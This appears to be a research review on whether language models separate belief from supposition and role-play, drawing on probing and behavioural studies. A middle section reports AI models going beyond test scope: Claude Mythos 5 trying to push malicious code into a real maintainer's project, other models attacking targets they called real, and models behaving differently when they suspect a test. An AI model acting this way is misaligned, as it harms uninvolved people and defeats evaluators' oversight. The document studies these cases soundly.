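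In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) studied the choice between England and France without Anna. They trained models to answer from either the prompt or prior knowledge, as instructed, and found a single direction in one layer that controlled which source the models used. The same direction worked in related models without this training, even when the prompt gave no such instruction. So there may be a further choice, beyond the frames in a text, about whether to go along with the text at all. But the direction controls the model's answer, and a model can answer "England" without believing it. In Sutradhar and Roger's study, when the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as its source.

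## Whether models act differently on what they believe and what they pretend

In folk psychology, people distinguish belief from pretence largely by what someone does when something depends on the truth. The student who dialled 911 as part of a game, for example, made sure that the call would not go through. Many language models can now use tools, so researchers can test whether models also act differently on what they believe and what they pretend. If a model answers that Paris is in England only because of its prompt, it should still choose a flight to France when a user asks it to book a trip to Paris.

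### Sixteen answers from one belief

Smolin and Wilder studied decisions by giving nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and survey experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They used 16 prompts for each case. In three, they asked how likely a claim was, such as that the patient had the disease or that a particular player was a werewolf. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet on the diagnosis.

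If z is the model's hidden degree of belief, the probability P that it says yes to a decision is given by

ln[P / (1 − P)] = α + β ln[z / (1 − z)]

where α and β are constants for that prompt. β has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The researchers inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time.

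Some of the decisions should also match. Someone who screens every patient with at least a 10% chance of disease should, for each of those patients, accept a bet that wins 9 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise, because the bet breaks even at 10%. The strongest models mostly treated such prompts alike, but weaker ones often bet only at higher probabilities than those at which they screened.

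So what a capable model says about a claim fits the choices it bases on that claim. But none of the prompts asked a model to suppose or pretend that the claim was true. The closest was "Imagine this is the final daytime vote of the game", which changes what is at stake but not the evidence about Jamie. Adding a second hidden number barely improved the predictions, which is unsurprising because nothing in the prompts separated belief from supposition. All the decisions were also only written answers, and a model that just took each description as given could have produced the same pattern.

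The study would be more relevant here if the researchers added "Suppose for the sake of argument that Jamie is a werewolf", then asked what the other players should conclude and whether to accept a bet on Jamie's actual role. The supposition should change the conclusions but not the decision about the bet, so one number could no longer predict both.

### Seen, injected and imagined

People can usually tell whether they are seeing a dog or imagining one. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ability in six vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They told each model that an experimenter might inject a "thought", then injected one by steering the model with the direction for a concept such as "dog". The model had to name what it saw, say whether it had received an injected thought, and name the thought.

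When shown a plain grey image, Gemma 3 27B named the injected concept as a thought, without also claiming to see it, in 35% of trials. In 972 trials without an injection, it reported one only 3 times. Ordinary steering doesn't explain this, because the same injection rarely produced the right word when the prompt asked for the first word that came to mind. No other model named the concept more often than it did in this first-word comparison.

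Gemma often got the source wrong, however.

| Condition | Named as a thought only | Reported as seen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 35% | 23% |
| No reminder that thoughts are separate from the image | 10% | 65% |
| Question about the injection comes before the question about the image | 0% | 17% |
| Concept injected where the model processes the image | 0% | 47% |

Replacing the grey image with a picture of some other object cut the 35% to 3%.

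The researchers tested imagining only briefly. They had Gemma write "This is a photo of a" followed by the name of the object in the picture, after telling it to imagine something else, telling it not to think about that other thing, or giving it neither instruction. In the later layers, the activations were closer to the other concept's direction under "imagine" than under "do not think" for 95% to 99% of concepts. The researchers did not ask Gemma whether it had seen or imagined the thing, so the result doesn't show that it could tell the difference.

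Believing and supposing could be different states in a model even if the model couldn't tell which one it was in. In folk psychology, belief and imagining must have different causes and effects, but people don't have to know which state they are in. A dog that dreams of food is in a different state from one that sees food, though it can't report either. Conversely, a model could learn to label its states correctly without the difference affecting anything else it does.

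We therefore learn more from what a model does with injected content when nobody asks about its source. For each of 108 photographs, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected an absent object as Gemma processed the image, and 87% of its captions mentioned the object. When they asked directly whether the object was in the photograph, Gemma answered yes 12% to 19% of the time, compared with 7% without an injection. Injecting something unrelated had a similar effect. The injected object influenced Gemma's captions as if it were in the photograph, but mostly not its answers to the direct question.

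### Telling a model that its target is real

An incident in July 2026 raised the same question about actions with real victims. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. The model had called the people involved "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In August the Institute was still unsure to what extent the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

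Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for the Institute without using the real internet. During long tasks, the model relies on a summary of earlier work. They made as many as 16 edits to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They let one copy of the model carry on with the task and asked another copy whether attacking would cause harm.

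After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope, but even with all 16 edits it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The model was evidently using the summary, but it responded much more to the prohibition than to the information about the maintainer.

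Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. This result depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

### Why the attack doesn't settle what the model believed

Folk psychology explains an action by a belief and a desire together, so the same attack can have different explanations. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the target being real, H how bad it considers harming a real person, and G how much it values finishing the task. A model that weighs these up will attack if

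p × H < G

If harm counts 20 times as much as finishing the task (H = 20), the model attacks only when p, its probability that the target is real, is below 0.05. A model that attacks when p is 0.9 must give harm at most slightly more weight than finishing. The replay measured neither p nor H, so Mythos 5 could have cared a fair amount about harm but been convinced that it was in a simulation, or it could have known the target was real and cared little about the harm.

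The model's answers don't settle p, because a model asked about the maintainer may simply repeat the summary. The target in the replay was also simulated, so a model that disbelieved the edits would have been right there, though wrong in the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often had bad reasons for thinking people were simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument they found, from any model, was for simulation.

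Such a one-sided view could still be a belief, like the father's belief that his son is innocent, if strong enough evidence could overturn it. Anthropic found some sign of this when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during tests. It first reported that the models believed their targets were simulated, but later said it had relied too heavily on what the models said.

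In the incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in its written reasoning for about 1% of the evidence. Anthropic then reran the model from just before it committed to the harmful plan. Evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. An explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan in every run, but in 22% of runs the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

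Mythos 5's search for a simulated target is better evidence than its answers, because it would have had no reason to look for one if its behavior didn't depend on whether the target was real. The search suggests that the distinction between real and simulated can guide what the model does, at least when the evidence is too clear to explain away.

A model can attack a real target without mistaking it for a pretend one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it mostly described as real, and 75% of the time it said it was authorised to do so. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often Opus acted, from 69% to about 67%. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were only reading pages or data. If the researchers had varied only how real the company seemed, they might have concluded that Opus treated it as pretend.

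Anthropic also used a tool that describes activations in words. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in its reasoning, the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool can make things up. The descriptions also don't provide a truth score for any particular claim.

### Models that suspect a test

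Newer models behaved better in these replays, but they also more often suspected they were being tested. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the Institute's replay. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that somebody might be testing its alignment. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replay because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

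A model that suspects it is being tested has less reason to hold back if it thinks the victims are simulated, but more reason if it thinks researchers are judging its conduct. In Anthropic's own simulated tests, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after saying that the environment was simulated. A model that behaves well in a replay may therefore believe that the victims are real, or only that researchers are judging it.

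### The same task as reality, simulation and story

A cleaner test would present one agent task in several frames and record both the model's actions and its truth scores. Anthropic's experiments come close because they made the same situation look more real or more simulated. But they had no story condition, and although the researchers read the activations in the original transcripts and in answers to follow-up questions, they didn't measure truth scores.

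The task should be harmless, and the "real" version should actually be real, so that a model is wrong if it suspects a simulation. For example, a model could be asked to clear a doctor's Friday morning, which has one appointment, and it could either cancel at once or ask the patient first. The patients would be played by volunteers who have agreed to take part and who really turn up. In the simulated version, the prompt says that the calendar is a copy and the patients are invented. In the third version, the model writes a story about a careless assistant while it still has access to the live calendar.

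| Version | What a considerate model would do | Score for "A patient needs this appointment" if it marks belief | If it marks what holds in the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live calendar | Ask first | High | High |
| Simulated copy | Cancel at once | Low | High |
| Story | Write that the assistant cancels, but leave the calendar alone | Low | High |

If the actions follow the second column while the score stays high throughout, the model is using something other than the truth direction to distinguish which patients are real. The researcher should also score "Real people use this calendar" in the first two versions, to check whether the model accepted what the prompt said. Every version should give the same permission to cancel, because Opus 4.7's actions depended more on whether it had permission than on whether the situation was real.

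If the model acted the same way in the first two versions, the result would be harder to interpret. Developers want models to behave in tests as they would in real use, so a well-trained model might ask first even when it is sure the patient is invented. To discourage this, the prompt for the simulated copy could say that asking wastes time and protects nobody.

Finally, the researcher could steer the model to lower the score of "A patient needs this appointment" while it uses the live calendar. If the direction functions as belief, the model should become more willing to cancel without asking. If the model starts to deny that the patient needs the appointment but still asks first, the direction controls what the model says but not what it does, like the slice that made Qwen call a blue cup red and still send it to Anna.

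## Why the experiments seem to disagree

Lampinen and colleagues found that a scripted conversation about chakras reversed Gemma's truth scores on that subject. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that when Llama was told to be Charles Darwin, the false beliefs of his day still scored well below ordinary truths. Both are role-play, so a single measure of belief should have given similar results. The results on fiction also look inconsistent. Probes trained on facts score true claims about novels above false ones, but a story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changes a model's scores for questions about the sun.

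The fiction results are easier to reconcile. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared claims about a story with other claims about the same story, while Lampinen and colleagues used a story and then most likely asked about the real world. A reader of Tolkien can know what Frodo did without changing her beliefs about the real world. The role-play results are harder to reconcile because the two studies differed in several ways at once.

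### Statements and answers

Lampinen and colleagues read the activation at a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own reply, while the persona researchers read it at the end of a statement in the user's message. The persona results did not change much when the researchers put the statements in the model's replies instead. So whose message contains the statement doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, though it plausibly could have, since a model playing Darwin has no reason to agree with everything a user types.

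Whether the prompt asks a question may matter more. Answering "Yes" to a question about chakras commits the character to an opinion, whereas the model can process a bare sentence about the aether without working out whether Darwin would accept it. In the prompts about Anna's cup, the signal that selected belief or reality appeared at the question. Steele and colleagues point out that intervening only at the colour word would show no separation between the two. The persona study may have tested for Darwin's point of view where the model had no need to represent it. Neither team reports trying the other's format.

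The choice of layer also complicates the comparison. The persona researchers trained their probe on bare sentences and applied it to sentences in chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe then did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30, but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. Some of the published shifts were measured at layer 30 and therefore deserve less weight. At layer 56, era beliefs again fell less than the matched falsehoods under all four methods and did not come to look true.

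### How the researchers trained the probes

A probe trained only on ordinary prompts may detect the answer the model is going to give instead of the truth. Jayabahu found this even in models that had merely been told to deceive rivals. At the final layer, probes trained only on conversations with allies had AUROCs of about 0.02 for the secret number when the model faced a rival, while probes trained on both kinds of conversation had AUROCs of 1. The ally-only probes also reached 1 at some earlier layers. Whether probes trained on the same data detect the truth or the model's answer can therefore depend on the layer.

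This could explain the reversal on opposite day, but not the one on chakras. Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day prompts in the chakra probe's training data, and the conversations had similar effects on a probe trained without those prompts. It doesn't explain the Darwin result either, because the persona researchers trained only on ordinary statements, which should have made their scores easier to reverse, if anything.

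Retraining the probe for each condition can also create apparent differences between conditions. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 versions of an instruction about deceiving rivals, without changing its weights. Probes retrained for each version had AUROCs from 0.08 to 1, as if some instructions had reversed the truth direction. But a single probe trained on a fifteenth version stayed between 0.875 and 1. For one instruction, both probes were perfect with allies, but with rivals the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.08 and the single probe had 0.986.

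The persona researchers had a good reason to retrain their probes, since changing a model's weights can rotate its truth direction. But in Llama, character training lowered the scores of modern truths only on the retrained probes, while in Qwen 3 8B it also lowered them slightly on the original model's probe. Both kinds of probe showed the rise in era beliefs in both models, so that result is better supported.

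### What the model said in its role

The two roles also had very different content. In the chakras script, the assistant makes claims about chakras at length, and the researchers then tested claims on the same subject. The Darwin prompt describes a modest Victorian naturalist who knows geology and has never heard of DNA, but it does not mention the aether. Fine-tuning used the same 300 questions for every persona, including "Do you believe people can truly change?" and one about a smell that brings back memories. Answering questions like these rarely requires a view on physics.

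So Llama mostly learned who Darwin was and how he talked, while Gemma had a record of defending the claims at issue. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, though neither study tests it. Repetition alone can't be the full explanation, because when two copies of a model argued about consciousness, Gemma's scores swung back and forth with the side it was speaking for.

The results depend less than one might expect on whether the researchers changed the prompt or the weights. A conversation, which changes only the prompt, moved the scores far more than fine-tuning on a persona did. Character training, which starts from a description of the person's outlook as well as their voice, also moved them more than persona fine-tuning. Training on bad medical advice doesn't fit this pattern, because it raised the scores of false claims about history that the training never mentioned.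 It also moved scores more than persona training with the same number of examples, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement either. The reversal appeared in Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, but the main persona model had 70 billion and its truth scores barely changed. Size may explain why the scores of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma hardly changed, since a small model's scores may stay steady only because it isn't tracking the role. In Steele and colleagues' tests, models with 7 billion parameters could reliably identify what an observer believed, but models with 3 billion could not. One of the smaller models was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy varied by 28 percentage points with the order of events.

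A researcher could separate these explanations with one model and one probe. Gemma would play Darwin in two conversations, one about his childhood and one in which he defends the aether. After each conversation, the researcher would score the aether claim both as a bare sentence and as a yes/no question. The character's earlier statements matter if the score reverses only after the second conversation, and the format matters if the score reverses only for the question.

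### The results against the three readings

The table compares the main results with the belief, frame and answer readings.

| Result | Belief | Frame | Answer | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional truths outscore fictional falsehoods (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*) | Fits if the model fills in "in the story" | Fits | Fits | None |
| A labelled story barely moves scores on its subject (Lampinen and colleagues) | Fits | Fits if the question is about the real world | Fits on the same condition | Belief, weakly |
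| Opposite day reverses an ordinary probe (Lampinen and colleagues) | Does not fit | Fits if the game counts as a make-believe world | Fits | Answer, fairly strongly |
| "Pretend you're a dishonest person" leaves ordinary probes near chance (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*) | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | None |
| The chakras conversation reverses scores on chakras but not on science (Lampinen and colleagues) | Fits only if the model was persuaded | Fits | Fits less well, since the probe's training included reversed answers | Frame, moderately |
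| Denying a true science premise removes most of its effect (Schouten and colleagues) | Fits only if the model readily believes prompts | Fits | Fits | Frame or answer, weakly |
| Prompted and fine-tuned personas leave era beliefs scoring low (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*) | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Belief, moderately |
| Character training raises era beliefs part of the way (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*) | Fits if training changed some beliefs | Fits in part | Fits in part | None |

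No reading explains every row, but the rows don't all describe the same measurement. The opposite day result favours the answer reading, but it comes from a probe that nobody had trained to resist opposite day, so we can infer little from it about a better probe. The premise result gets only a weak rating because random letters also changed the scores. Those scores also depended on training. The average probability of a science answer supported by its premises rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when Schouten and colleagues trained the probe on claims that followed affirmed premises.

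The result for the dishonest person may come from a rotated truth direction. Contradictory background text rotated this direction in the experiments of Adarsh and colleagues. If an instruction to be dishonest does the same, an ordinary probe would lose accuracy under either reading.

### Truth or plausible text

A sceptic could say that all these scores measure how likely or plausible a sentence is. Researchers do not always distinguish clearly between plausibility and truth. Bertolazzi and colleagues, for instance, call the direction that separates true conclusions from false ones a "plausibility" direction. The picture captions used by Schouten and colleagues have a related flaw, because one can often guess the right label from the claim alone. One of their probes was 63% accurate without using the premises.

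*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested whether activations still separate true statements from false ones as the statements look less like pretraining text. Its subtitle, "Truthfulness Representations Rely on Superficial Resemblance", states the conclusion. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a truth score to work on any sentence, but it doesn't show that the score measures resemblance. People also judge a claim more reliably when its wording is familiar, and they are still judging whether it is true.

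Likelihood also predicts the role-play results poorly. A sentence about people living in the sun becomes much more likely after a story about them, and a sentence about the aether becomes more likely when Darwin is speaking, but neither came to look true. Era beliefs such as the aether also didn't start with higher scores than other falsehoods, even though old books state them as fact. In the original Llama, their average raw score was −1.10, slightly below the −0.97 of the matched falsehoods and far below the 0.41 of claims that were true both then and now. This also counts against the earlier suggestion that old texts explain why era beliefs start fairly high on the calibrated scale.

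Plausibility is therefore unlikely to explain every shift, but it could still explain some. Researchers could check by recording the probability the model assigns to each sentence in each context and comparing the truth scores of equally likely sentences.

### Whose belief it is

The belief reading assumes there is someone to have the belief. On Shanahan's view, a language model plays characters and has no beliefs of its own. As *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes it, the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues (2026) explains the role-playing as a result of pretraining, which teaches a language model to take on the point of view of whoever wrote a text, so it keeps choosing the character that best suits the context.

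If that is right, the reversal on chakras might not count against the belief reading. The score could be tracking the beliefs of the mystic, who sincerely accepts the claims. Comparing the scores before and after the conversation would then mean comparing two believers, so the difference would not show that one believer was pretending.

But in that case the scores should also have followed Darwin, and they mostly didn't. The fine-tuned personas often gave up an era belief without dropping the role. Chalmers distinguishes a model that merely plays a role from one that has realized it, and these personas seem closer to role-playing.

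Schouten and colleagues consider their results valuable regardless of who holds the apparent beliefs. That is reasonable for a study of how premises affect conclusions, but less satisfactory for a study of quarantine, which requires the same subject to believe one thing while supposing another. Researchers could treat a claim as the model's own only if its score persists when the character changes, as with Gemma's answers about science. This would give them a fixed subject but exclude anything the model had just learned from good evidence in the conversation.

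### Whether activations can reveal attitudes at all

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can tell belief from similar attitudes. They point out that a probe's result depends on which concepts the researcher chooses to probe for. In the Othello network, probes for "black" and "white" squares gave very different results from probes based on whose turn it was. Like Levinstein and Herrmann before them, they warn that a truth probe might do as well with labels such as "widely believed by experts" as with "true".

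Friedman and Duede's main example is acceptance in Bratman's sense, as when a builder budgets for expensive materials whether or not he believes they will be expensive. Accepted claims can cover many subjects, fit together and guide what people do, so they could meet much the same requirements as beliefs. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the evidence and the practical stakes. Belief should respond to the evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the stakes. Friedman and Duede think probing is too coarse to detect this difference and want researchers to study behaviour across many realistic settings.

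They are right about a probe trained and tested on lists of plain facts. But a researcher can vary the evidence and the stakes in the prompt and measure the truth score each time, much as in the proposed comparison of supposing with learning. And some internal readings are robust. The signal that Steele and colleagues found for "Anna believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

Behaviour is ambiguous too. A model trained on bad medical advice defended false claims of every kind, including harmless ones whose truth scores had hardly changed. Among the fine-tuned personas, truth scores helped predict which claims a model would defend, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.21. The relationship held when the researchers used the change in each score during training instead of the score itself, so it did not arise only because some claims were more plausible from the start.

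*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason not to treat a probe as the model's real opinion when it disagrees with the model's answer. The paper compared probes with answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both now very old. On science exam questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time, a probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two 90.5%. Since the average did better than the probe alone, the probe had not captured everything the model knew. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the answer was uncertain, and confident contradictions were rare on two of the three sets of questions.

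Some of the behavioural evidence that Friedman and Duede want is available. Smolin and Wilder inferred a degree of belief from several answers about the same case and used it to predict a capable model's decisions. A researcher could compare this inferred belief with the truth score for the same claim, first in ordinary prompts and then after asking the model to suppose the opposite. If the two agree in ordinary prompts but only the truth score changes with the supposition, the truth score is not measuring the belief that guides the model's decisions.
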